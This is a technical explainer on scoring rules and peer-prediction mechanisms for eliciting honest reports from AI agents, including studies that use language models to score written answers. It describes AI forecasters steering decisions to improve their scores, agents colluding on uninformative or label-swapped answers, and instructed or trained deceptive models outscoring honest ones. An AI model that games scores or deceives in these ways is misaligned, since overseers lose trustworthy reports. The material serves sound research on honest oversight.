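The second term removes, on average, the part of the squared error that comes from chance, so the expected penalty is $(f(r)-r)^2$. In the reviewer example, the expected penalty is zero only at $r = 0.5$. With the two repair plans, A would have no reason to prefer the workaround, because an honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero under either plan. A would also have no reason to be honest about the plan the team rejects. The team can't get repeated outcomes from a single repair, but it can get them from a simulated task that it can restart many times.

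### How to tell whether AI forecasters are doing this

Whether a trained model learns to steer depends on where its training data come from. If it learns from stored cases, where the plan and outcome were already fixed, steering can't improve its score. In reinforcement learning on live decisions, the reward depends partly on how the report affected the team's actions, so training can favor steering even if the model doesn't reason about it. Hudson lists other ways steering could arise: a model may search for the forecast with the best expected score, developers may keep whichever models score best in use, or a model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it detects that its forecasts affect decisions.

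The usual records won't reveal the problem. If A always understates the better plan's chance of success in the example, about 5 percent of the chosen plans work, just as A forecast, and its average squared error is only 0.0475. One warning sign is that the forecasting error and the team's success rate fall together. The team can test for the problem directly by carrying out some rejected plans chosen at random, preferably in a sandbox. If plans that A rated at 0.04 work 60 percent of the time, A's forecasts for those plans are badly wrong. This could also be an honest mistake, so the team should check whether the error shrinks when A's forecasts don't affect the choice.

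The coordinator can detect influence on events by ignoring the forecast in a random subset of cases and assigning reviewers as if the forecast were 0.5. In the reviewer example, patches with a forecast of 1 would be ready 80 percent of the time when the coordinator acts on the forecast and 50 percent of the time when it doesn't. Dividing this 30-point difference by 0.5, the change in the forecast it acts on, gives the influence of 0.6. The team can use that figure to work out how far a forecaster that maximizes its score would depart from the truth.

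## Scoring short answers when no outcome is available

Every payment so far depends on an outcome that the team observes at least some of the time. But no test can settle whether a patch is easy to maintain, and a fault that takes a year to appear comes too late to affect what an agent earns today. Peer prediction handles questions like these by scoring an agent's report against other agents' reports.

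Suppose A, B and C each examine a patch privately and answer "works" or "broken". An agent's private finding is called its signal, and an honest agent reports it. The simplest rule, used in the earlier example of matching verdicts, rewards A for agreeing with B. This rule can discourage honesty when one answer is more common. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85 percent of good products and 45 percent of bad ones. After a bad experience, a buyer still expects the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a reward for agreement would lead the first buyer to report a good experience.

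### Scoring the forecast that an answer implies

Miller and colleagues treat each answer as a forecast of another agent's answer. They assume the designer knows how often patches work and how accurate the agents' checks are. The designer uses A's answer $a$ to compute $g(b\mid a)$, the probability that an honest B would answer $b$ if $a$ were A's true signal. The designer then scores this forecast against B's actual answer with a proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, A's score is $\ln g(b\mid a)$.

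Honesty is an equilibrium. If B is honest and A's signal is $s$, A's belief about B's answer is $g(\cdot\mid s)$. A's answer determines which forecast the designer scores, and because the score is proper, A maximizes its expected score by answering $s$. Honesty is strictly best if different signals imply different forecasts. A doesn't have to calculate anything, but it has to trust that the designer calculates the forecasts correctly.

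Take the earlier two-check example, in which half of all patches work and each check is right 70 percent of the time. B's signal matches A's with probability 0.58, so A's expected payment is

$$0.58\ln0.58+0.42\ln0.42=-0.680$$

if it is honest, and

$$0.58\ln0.42+0.42\ln0.58=-0.732$$

if it lies.

The margin of 0.052 is small, but the designer can increase it by multiplying all the payments. If A skips the check and guesses, it expects −0.706, so running the check is worth only 0.026. If the check costs A 0.1, the designer has to multiply the payments by about four to make it worthwhile. Scaling also works against an outside benefit. If answering "works" brings A a benefit of $b$, a multiplier above $b/0.052$ makes it unprofitable to lie about a negative check. Scaling doesn't fully solve this problem for agents that report probabilities near a cutoff, because they can tell arbitrarily small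 lies, which isn't possible for an agent that answers yes or no.

The designer's probabilities also have to match A's own. Suppose A knows that 90 percent of patches to this module work, while the designer assumes that half do. After a negative check, A still gives the patch a 0.79 probability of working and expects B's check to be positive with probability 0.62. The designer's forecast for B's check is 0.58 if A answers "works" and 0.42 if it answers "broken". Since 0.58 is closer to 0.62, A would score better on average by answering "works", even though its check was negative. If the designer also used 90 percent, answering "broken" would give a forecast of 0.62, and A would do best to be honest. Miller and colleagues suggest letting agents report such background knowledge separately, preferably before they examine the case.

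Agents can also answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The designer updates its probabilities after every answer and scores each agent against the next agent's answer. The last agent has no successor to be scored against, so it has no reason to be honest. The agent before it then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues prevent this by hiding the last three answers until all three agents have replied, then scoring those agents against one another in a ring.

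### Uninformative equilibria

Suppose B and C answer "works" about every patch. Whatever its check found, A then scores $\ln0.58=-0.545$ if it also answers "works" and $\ln0.42=-0.868$ if it answers "broken". All three agents do best to keep answering "works", since each scores more than the −0.680 it would expect if everyone were honest and saves the effort of running its checks.

This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the agents' reports don't depend on their signals. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls such equilibria an "Achilles heel" of peer prediction because they could lead otherwise honest agents to lie. It cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings for two agents who answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else. In that setting, every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an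 uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff.

Miller and colleagues make the payments add up to zero by having each agent pay for another agent's score, but this only partly helps. The agents can't all gain by answering "works", but they don't lose by it either, because identical agents earn zero on average whether they all do this or all answer honestly, and honest agents still have to run their checks.

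Experiments with people have had mixed results on how much uninformative equilibria matter. Shnayder and colleagues cite one that found compelling evidence that they cause trouble and another in which they did not appear to. The second offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to settle on the same one.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modified version of the original rule, under which honest reporting scores strictly higher than any other equilibrium. The designer still has to know the full prior. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement: asking the agents for the prior, or giving them many similar questions.

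### Asking what the others will answer

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, takes the first approach. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts what share of all respondents will give each answer. An agent that answers $a$ and predicts a share $y_k$ for each answer $k$ earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a}+\alpha\sum_k \bar x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the actual share of answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first term is the information score, which rewards an answer that is more common than the respondents predicted. The second is the prediction score, a logarithmic score for the agent's own prediction.

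With many honest agents in the two-check example, those with a positive check predict that 58 percent will answer "works", and those with a negative check predict 42 percent. If the patch works, 70 percent answer "works" and the geometric mean of the predictions is 53 percent, so that answer has an information score of $\ln(0.70/0.53)$, or about 0.28. If the patch is broken, the same answer scores −0.43. After a positive check, A therefore expects an information score of 0.07 from answering "works" and −0.22 from answering "broken".

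This is because A's signal is evidence about the other signals. After a positive check, A expects more positive checks than the others do on average, because some of the others have seen negative ones.

If every agent answers "works" and predicts that all the others will too, both terms are zero. An honest agent expects 0.07 from the information score and −0.07 from the prediction score, so with $\alpha=1$ it also scores zero on average. With $\alpha=0.5$, it scores 0.035 on average, which is more than it would get if every agent gave the constant answer.

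The agents need to share a prior, although the designer doesn't need to know it. Suppose A thinks that half of all patches work, while everyone else thinks 90 percent do. A expects the others to overestimate how many will answer "works". Even after a positive check, A's expected information score is about −0.19 for "works" and 0.12 for "broken", so A expects to score higher by lying.

The rule also needs many respondents. In a team of three, the actual shares could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and A's own answer would change the share used to score it. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) discusses a later version that works for small groups, and points out that agents can earn the maximum reward under it by all giving the same answer.

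### Subtracting agreement across different questions

A team that reviews many patches can tell informed agreement from blind agreement. If A and B always answer "works", they agree about the same patch, but A's answer about one patch also agrees with B's answer about another. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the second kind of agreement. In the simplest version, A earns

$$\mathbf 1[a_j=b_j]-\mathbf 1[a_k=b_l],$$

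where both agents judged patch $j$, and $k$ and $l$ are two other patches, one judged by A and the other by B.

In the two-check example, honest agents agree about the same patch with probability 0.58 and about different patches with probability 0.50, so each earns 0.08 on average. If both always answer "works", each earns $1-1=0$. Random answers also earn zero on average, whatever their frequencies, because answers that don't depend on the patch agree equally often in both comparisons. An agent that reports the opposite of its check's result while its peer is honest earns $0.42-0.50=-0.08$ on average.

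Subtracting this agreement also keeps the score from favoring an answer just because it is common. Suppose 95 percent of patches work, and A's check is negative. A still expects B's check to be positive with probability 0.656, so a reward for agreement alone would favor answering "works". But B answers "works" for about 68 percent of all patches and "broken" for the other 32 percent. After subtracting the agreement expected from these rates, A's expected score is -0.024 for "works" and 0.024 for "broken".

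The incentive is weak when one answer is nearly always right. If a share $\pi$ of patches work and each check is right with probability $p$, an honest agent's average reward is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)^2.$$

This falls from 0.08 when half of the patches work to 0.015 when 95 percent do. Dasgupta and Ghosh scale the rewards to make effort worthwhile, and the scale has to be about five times as large when 95 percent of the patches work as when half do.

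They prove that no equilibrium gives agents a higher score than the one in which they all work hard and answer honestly. But one other pattern gives the same score. If A and B both swap the labels, saying "broken" after a positive check and "works" after a negative one, they still agree about the same patch 58 percent of the time and score 0.08.

The designer can't tell from the answers alone whether agents have swapped the labels. If 60 percent of patches work and the agents are honest, the log looks exactly the same as it would if 40 percent worked and every agent reported the opposite. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) therefore assumes that the designer knows whether more than half of the events happen, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. A trusted agent can also rule out swapping. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if every question has some chance, however small,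 of reaching an honest agent that is right more than half the time, working hard and answering honestly is essentially the only equilibrium. The designer doesn't have to know which agent that is.

### Questions with more than two answers

Agents might instead grade a patch as sound, slightly faulty or badly faulty. A rule that counts only exact agreement can then reward agents for being vague. Suppose the probabilities of each pair of signals are as follows, with A's signal in the rows and B's in the columns:

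| | Sound | Slight fault | Bad fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Slight fault | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Bad fault | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Two honest agents give the same grade to the same patch 62 percent of the time and to different patches 37.5 percent of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.245. If both call every fault bad, even the slight ones, the figures rise to 80 and 50 percent, so each earns more, 0.30, by hiding how serious the faults are.

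Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact agreement works when an agent's signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. The condition fails here, because a slight fault in A's check makes a bad fault in B's more likely. They found that grades on a large online course platform violated the condition too.

Their solution, Correlated Agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of signals $i$ and $j$, define

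$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j).$$

Two answers match if their $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, which means the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. The agent earns one point for a match on the same question and loses one for a match across different questions. In the example, a slight and a bad fault now match each other, and honest agents earn 0.30.

Agents can't do better on average than by answering honestly. Honest agents earn, on average, the sum of all positive $\Delta_{ij}$. Any other way of turning signals into answers also earns a sum of entries of $\Delta$, but that sum may include negative entries or leave out positive ones, so it can't exceed the honest total. If the agents ignore their signals, they earn zero.

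Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No pattern of reports scores higher than honesty, and every uninformed pattern scores strictly lower, but an informed pattern may tie with honesty. Calling every fault bad still scores 0.30, so the rule doesn't discourage it. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two signals have the same set of matches. Slight and bad faults violate this condition because each matches both itself and the other.

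The designer has to know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, but not the actual probabilities. With enough questions, the designer can estimate the signs of these correlations from the agents' reports, and the guarantee then holds up to a small error.

### A score based on determinants

Under Correlated Agreement, A's best answer still depends on what B does. If B swaps the labels, A scores best by swapping them too. Kong's 2020 determinant-based score makes honesty a best strategy for A whatever B does, provided that each agent uses the same strategy on every question.

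In the two-check example, the probabilities of each pair of answers from honest agents form the matrix

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.29&0.21\\0.21&0.29\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $0.29^2-0.21^2=0.04$. Suppose A follows some fixed habit, such as answering "works" after a tenth of its negative checks. This multiplies $U$ by a matrix of probabilities whose rows each add to one. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and a matrix of this kind has a determinant between −1 and 1. It reaches either extreme only if A is honest or relabels its answers one for one. Every other habit brings the determinant of the answers closer to zero, so A maximizes the squared determinant by being honest, whatever habit B has applied.

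The designer can't observe $U$, but it can estimate the squared determinant without bias from four yes-or-no questions. It splits the questions into two pairs and, for each pair, counts the combinations of the two agents' answers in a two-by-two table. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. A table's determinant is 1 if each agent answers "works" once and "broken" once and they agree on which patch is which, −1 if they disagree on which is which, and 0 otherwise. In the example, each determinant averages 0.08, so the payment averages $0.08^2=0.0064$. In general, the method needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers.

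This strong guarantee requires only four questions, but the payment is very noisy. In the example, it is zero in 93 percent of sets, 1 in 3.6 percent and −1 in 3.0 percent. The score also gives A no reason to use the right labels. If only A swaps the labels, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, swapping them would lower A's expected score when B is honest.

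### Recovering a proper score from an unreliable peer

The rules above reward an answer, but a coordinator that combines forecasts needs probabilities. Liu and colleagues score a probability report against a peer's verdict and correct the score for how often the peer is wrong.

The correction is necessary because applying a proper score to B's verdict as if it were the truth would lead A to misreport its belief. If A believes that a patch has a 0.7 chance of working and B's check is right 70 percent of the time, A expects B to answer "works" with probability 0.58, so A would report 0.58 instead of 0.7.

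Let $y$ be the true outcome and $z$ the peer's verdict, with 1 for "works". The peer misses a working patch with probability $e_+$ and approves a broken one with probability $e_-$. The designer starts with any proper score $S(r,y)$ and looks for a payment $R(r,z)$ that has the same average as $S$ for each true outcome:

$$(1-e_+)R(r,1)+e_+R(r,0)=S(r,1),$$
$$e_-R(r,1)+(1-e_-)R(r,0)=S(r,0).$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

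$$R(r,1)=\frac{(1-e_-)S(r,1)-e_+S(r,0)}{1-e_+-e_-},$$
$$R(r,0)=\frac{(1-e_+)S(r,0)-e_-S(r,1)}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

A solution exists unless $e_++e_-=1$, in which case the peer's verdict carries no information. The average of $R$ equals $S$ whether or not the patch works. A therefore expects the same payment as from a real test, provided that its evidence and the peer's errors are independent given the truth.

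With both error rates at 0.3 and the quadratic score, an agent that reports 0.7 scores 1.21 if the peer says "works" and 0.21 if it says "broken". If A believes 0.7 and reports it, its expected score is $0.58\times1.21+0.42\times0.21=0.79$. If it believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, its expected score is 0.75. Both are the same as the expected scores from a real test.

However, the payments vary more. Liu and colleagues show that the variance is inversely proportional to $(1-e_+-e_-)^2$. For A's honest report of 0.7, the variance is about 7 times as high as with a real test. With a peer that is right only 55 percent of the time, it is about 120 times as high.

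The designer also has to find the error rates without seeing any outcomes. For this it uses three peers who judge the same patches. Let $\alpha$, now a frequency, be how often one peer says "works", $\beta$ how often two both say it, and $\gamma$ how often all three do. A peer says "works" with probability $u=1-e_+$ about a working patch and $v=e_-$ about a broken one. If a share $\pi$ of patches work, then

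$$\alpha=\pi u+(1-\pi)v,\quad \beta=\pi u^2+(1-\pi)v^2,\quad \gamma=\pi u^3+(1-\pi)v^3.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ solve $x^2=ax-b$, with $a=u+v$ and $b=uv$. Averaging this equation over patches gives $\beta=a\alpha-b$, and multiplying it by $x$ before averaging gives $\gamma=a\beta-b\alpha$. The designer solves these two equations for $a$ and $b$, then finds $u$ and $v$ as the roots of the quadratic.

If 60 percent of patches work and the peers are right 70 percent of the time, the observed frequencies are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.2166. They give $a=1$ and $b=0.21$, so the roots are 0.7 and 0.3. Either root could be $u$, because the frequencies would be the same if 40 percent of patches worked and the peers had swapped the labels. The designer has to know whether most patches work to choose the right root, so the method fails if exactly half do.

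If all of A's peers swap the labels, the designer can detect this and correct for it, and A still does best by reporting its belief. The same is true of any other fixed habit that leaves the peers' reports informative. If their reports carry no information, A earns nothing, whatever it reports. A's own reports don't enter the estimate of its peers' error rates, so A can't manipulate the correction.

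Liu and colleagues also collect probabilities from the peers and randomly convert each one into a verdict, so that a report of 0.8 becomes "works" 80 percent of the time. The random draw adds noise. In the example, an honest peer that reports 0.7 or 0.3 produces a wrong verdict 42 percent of the time instead of 30, and the variance of A's payment rises to about 46 times what it would be with a real test. The team also needs at least four agents, so that each has three peers, and the guarantee is exact only in the limit of many agents and questions. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the corrected scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did.

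### What each rule needs

| Rule | What an agent reports | Agents and questions | What the designer must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | An answer | Two agents, one question | How often each pair of signals occurs | Honesty is an equilibrium, but constant answers may pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction of the others' answers | Many agents, one question | Nothing, but the agents must share a prior | Honesty is the best-paying equilibrium |
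| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes or no | Two agents, three questions | That agents are right more than half the time | Honesty is the best-paying equilibrium, tied with swapped labels |
| Correlated Agreement | One of several answers | Two agents, two or three questions | Which pairs of signals are positively correlated | Nothing pays more than honesty, and uninformed answers pay less |
| Determinant-based score | One of several answers | Two agents, at least twice as many questions as possible answers | Nothing | Honesty is a best strategy whatever the peer's habits, tied with relabeling |
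| Surrogate scoring | A probability | At least four agents and preferably many, with many questions | Whether most events happen | Honesty is a best strategy whatever the peers' habits, and pays as much as a proper score on average |

The last four rules also assume that the questions are alike, meaning that each question's true answer and signals come from the same distribution, independently of the other questions. A set of patches for both typing errors and race conditions would violate this assumption if the agents can tell the two kinds of bug apart. They could then earn rewards for agreeing about the kind of bug without checking whether the patch works.

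For a team of three that needs yes-or-no verdicts on many similar patches, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is probably the best one to try first. It requires little knowledge and only two agents per patch, and its payments are less noisy than the determinant rule's. A team that needs probabilities would have to recruit more agents or test some of its patches.

### Agents that learn from their rewards

Agents that learn by trial and error may never reach the honest equilibrium. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study this for two agents that judge a long series of patches. Before each one, an agent chooses among four options: report its signal, report the opposite, always say "works", or always say "broken". The payment is the yes-or-no form of Correlated Agreement applied to successive patches. On patch $t$, A earns

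$$\mathbf 1[a_t=b_t]-\mathbf 1[a_t=b_{t-1}].$$

Agents have no regret, in the sense used here, if they earn about as much per round as the best single option would have earned. Feng and colleagues first show that this isn't enough to make them honest. They prove that for every rule that looks back over a fixed number of patches, some no-regret agents never become honest.

For example, suppose A and B both answer "works" for odd-numbered patches and "broken" for even-numbered ones. They always agree about the current patch, and A's answer never matches B's previous one, so each earns 1 per patch instead of 0.08. Neither has any regret, because each of the four options would have earned about zero on average against this sequence. The equilibrium results rule out such schemes by assuming an agent uses the same strategy on every patch.

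The positive result is that two agents with positively correlated signals eventually settle on the same option, either honesty or swapped labels, if both learn in a certain way. Each agent's choice must depend only on how much each option would have earned so far. Agents must also treat the four options alike apart from their totals, favor those with higher totals, and almost always choose the leading option once its lead is large. Versions of two common algorithms with fixed settings meet these conditions. One is multiplicative weights, and the other is follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest.

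The payment rule keeps constant answers from taking over. If A had always said "works", its total earnings after $T$ patches would be

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbf 1[b_t=1]-\mathbf 1[b_{t-1}=1]\big)=\mathbf 1[b_T=1]-\mathbf 1[b_0=1],$$

where 1 stands for "works". All the terms in between cancel, so the total always stays between −1 and 1, whatever B does. The totals for honesty and for reporting the opposite are exact negatives of each other, so one can build up a large lead as the other falls behind.

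In the two-check example, if A is mostly honest while B mostly reports the opposite, the option each agent uses most loses 0.08 per patch on average, so this state can't last. If both are mostly honest, honesty gains 0.08 per patch, which makes them more likely to stay honest. The same happens with reporting the opposite if both mostly do that. By contrast, under the original rule of Miller and colleagues, once two agents mostly answer "works", their rewards reinforce that answer.

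Chance determines which of the two conventions the agents adopt. If the designer divides a larger team into fixed pairs, some pairs could become honest while others swap the labels, and averaging their answers would cancel out much of the information. Identifying the swapped pairs would require a few patches with known outcomes, or some knowledge of how often patches work.

Sergey Alexeev found a gap in the original 2022 theorem. A revised version fixes it by requiring an agent's chance of choosing a trailing option to shrink fast enough as the lead grows. Without this condition, the chance of choosing the common option still approaches 1, but an agent might never stop occasionally trying other options.

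Feng and colleagues also ran simulations, but these don't test the theorem. The program generated signals that violated the assumption of positive correlation, and the published measure of convergence also counted pairs that had settled on a constant answer.

The theorem covers yes-or-no signals and agents that know what all four options would have earned on every patch, but reinforcement learning usually scores only the answers a model gave. The agents must also make their random choices independently, and an operator who trains one model to play both A and B changes both agents with every update.

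## Applying peer prediction to language models and written answers

A verdict of "works" or "broken" leaves out most of what a reviewer knows, so the team may ask for a written review instead. Suppose A writes that two threads can change the same cache entry, and B writes that the lock opens too early. They have found the same fault, but a rule that counts matching answers would treat their reviews as disagreeing. The number of possible reviews is practically unlimited, yet Correlated Agreement would need to know which pairs of reviews tend to occur together, and the determinant-based score needs at least twice as many questions as possible answers.

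A language model can get around this because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or parts of words). If B's review becomes more probable when the model is given A's review first, the two reviews have something in common, even if they share few words.

### Paying an agent for improving a forecast

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, assign three agents the roles of source, target and expert. The source and the target each submit an answer. The expert forecasts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. Let $Q$ and $Q^+$ be the probabilities that the first and second forecasts gave to the target's actual answer. The expert earns $\ln Q+\ln Q^+$, the source earns $\ln Q^+-3\ln Q$, and the target earns nothing. The mechanism randomly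 selects which of the two answering agents is the source, so both have a reason to take their answers seriously.

The source can't affect $Q$, so it does best by making the second forecast as good as possible. In the two-check example, an expert with no evidence of its own starts at $Q=0.5$. $Q^+$ is 0.58 if the two answers agree and 0.42 if they don't. An honest answer improves the forecast's logarithmic score by 0.013 on average, while a lie worsens it by 0.039. The difference of 0.052 is the same as under Miller and colleagues' rule, but here the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities because the expert supplies them.

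The factor of 3 makes the three payments add up to $2(\ln Q^+-\ln Q)$. On average, this is twice the mutual information between the two answers, given what the expert already knows. Mutual information measures how much one variable helps to predict another, and an agent can't increase it by altering its answer without new evidence (the data processing inequality). The agents' total payment is therefore highest when everyone is honest, although they would earn the same if they relabeled the answers one for one. If everyone always answers "works", the expert can predict the target perfectly without help, and the total is zero.

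The proof assumes that the agents are risk neutral and share a common prior. It also assumes that, for any two signals the source might have, there is at least some evidence the expert might hold for which the two signals would lead to different forecasts. Under these assumptions, the rule works with three agents and a single question, whereas most of the rules in the previous section need many similar questions.

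Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that a learning algorithm could replace the expert, but warn that it may need to see the questions. Two film critics might agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, and an algorithm that saw only their ratings would miss this. They also describe a version that rewards the target for the improvement in the forecast. This version suits an algorithm that needs many answers to improve its forecast noticeably, but it requires the logarithmic score. In their counterexample with the quadratic score, an agent receives 0.099 for misreporting and 0.088 for being honest.

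### A language model in the expert's role

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use one or more language models as experts. To score A's answer against B's, they first show the scoring model three earlier questions with both agents' answers, followed by the new question and A's answer. They then feed in B's actual answer and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. They repeat this without any of A's answers and subtract. Agent $s$ earns the sum of these differences over the other agents $t$ and the scoring models $j$:

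$$\sum_t\sum_j\big[\ln P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P_j(A_t)\big].$$

For example, if B's review has a log-probability of −60 on its own and −48 after A's review, A earns 12 points. Since the answers in the experiments were usually 300 to 1,000 words long, most of a score comes from the reasoning and wording rather than the conclusion. The algorithm as printed also pairs each answer with itself, but the proof excludes these pairs. A designer should exclude them too, because a false answer predicts itself as well as a true one does.

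According to the first theorem, which assumes a common prior, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof works for the agents that answer, whose average scores again equal mutual information, but not for the experts. An expert's payment, which is the same as in Schoenebeck and Yu's rule, is highest when every answer is the same and therefore easy to predict. This doesn't affect Schoenebeck and Yu's result, because they claim only that honesty maximizes the total payment. The gap was harmless in Qiu and colleagues' experiments because the scoring models were fixed and received no reward.

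But a fixed scoring model creates a different problem, because the proof assumes that the expert knows how the agents behave and interprets their answers accordingly. In the two-check example, an expert that always treated answers as honest would give A $\ln(0.58/0.5)=0.148$ points each time A and B both answered "works" without running their checks, more than ten times what honest agents earn on average. If the expert accounted for this habit, A would earn nothing. The three earlier questions in the prompt may help the scoring model detect the habit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

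Models trained on different data won't share a prior. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem assumes instead that every agent's and expert's prior is an independent draw from one population. It requires averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability $1-\delta$, no agent can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying while the others are honest, provided that the number of agents $n$ and the number of experts $m$ satisfy

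$$m,n\ \ge\ \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\Big).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, $L_0$ limits how far two priors can differ on an answer, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. The idea is that an agent might tailor a lie to one expert's expectations, but not to those of a large and varied group.

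The group has to be very large. Suppose $I_0+L_0=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, which is just below what an agent loses by lying in the two-check example. For yes-or-no answers, the formula then gives about 1,300 agents and as many experts. For texts of up to 1,023 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. The true requirement may be higher, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which normally requires a sample proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$.

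### Equilibrium, training and evaluation

The theorems show that honesty is an equilibrium, at least approximately. They don't show that training would lead models to that equilibrium, since models could settle on another one or on none. They also don't show that the scores can pick out honest answers from models that were never trained on the scores, because the theorems apply only to models that are trying to maximize them. Qiu and colleagues note that, from theory alone, one would expect the scores to work only for models trained on them.

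Their main training test started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first lowered its accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the size, scored the answers. For each question, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and they trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on ratings from a model acting as a judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

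The result is impressive for such a weak scoring model, but it provides little evidence about whether training reaches the honest equilibrium. Three of the four copies were honest, so the preferred answer probably came from an honest copy most of the time. The damaged model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it could not search for answers that would exploit the scoring model. A stronger test would score the trained model's own new answers throughout training and check whether their accuracy kept rising with their scores.

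In the evaluation tests, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then checked how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. A judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the scoring model, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a scoring model that can't answer the question itself has to rely more on the source's answer, so a good answer helps it more and a false one does more damage.

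Size doesn't fully explain the results. In comparisons of honest and deceptive copies on single questions, the honest copy scored higher 80 percent of the time with a 360-million-parameter scoring model and 3-billion-parameter agents, but only 44 percent of the time with a 3-billion-parameter scoring model and 7-billion-parameter agents. The best result, 81 percent, came from a scoring model larger than the agents.

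They also checked whether the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. The same trend appeared with equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents from three model families, and also with MisleadLM, a model that became deceptive through training on human feedback rather than through instructions.

### Where the scores stop tracking the truth

The relationship between scores and accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared the average score and accuracy of three sizes of Llama in each subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. A team should therefore test the method on questions with known answers from its own field before relying on it.

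The choice of scoring model matters too. The next table gives the correlation between an individual answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for a group of agents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the scoring or judge model | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
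| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to correlating a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. This can only partly explain them, because normally distributed scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome if half of the answers were right.

Shared errors are one possible cause of the negative values. Suppose two agents always give the same answer and are right 80 percent of the time. A weak scoring model that can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one gives each a probability of 0.5, so every answer scores $\ln(1/0.5)=0.69$. A stronger scoring model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. A right answer then scores only $\ln(1/0.8)=0.22$, while a shared mistake scores $\ln(1/0.2)=1.61$. This happens because the score measures how informative an answer is about other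 answers, and an unexpected mistake that others repeat is very informative.

Deceptive majorities cause a related failure. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the scoring model, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers outscored them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the scoring model, the honest copies still outscored two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three.

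In the same experiment, with SmolLM-360M, Qiu and colleagues also changed one agent's answers from honest to deceptive while keeping the other agents' answers fixed. That agent's score fell on the whole, even when most of the other agents were deceptive. A rule can thus give an agent a reason to be honest without reliably identifying which agents are honest, so the incentive to be honest and the ranking of agents need separate tests.

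### Asking whether two answers have the same source

The log-probability of a text also depends on its formatting and phrasing, so agents may be able to raise their scores through shared habits of style. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaces the log-probabilities with a judgment that any language model can make, namely whether two responses appear to come from the same source, such as the same document or patch.

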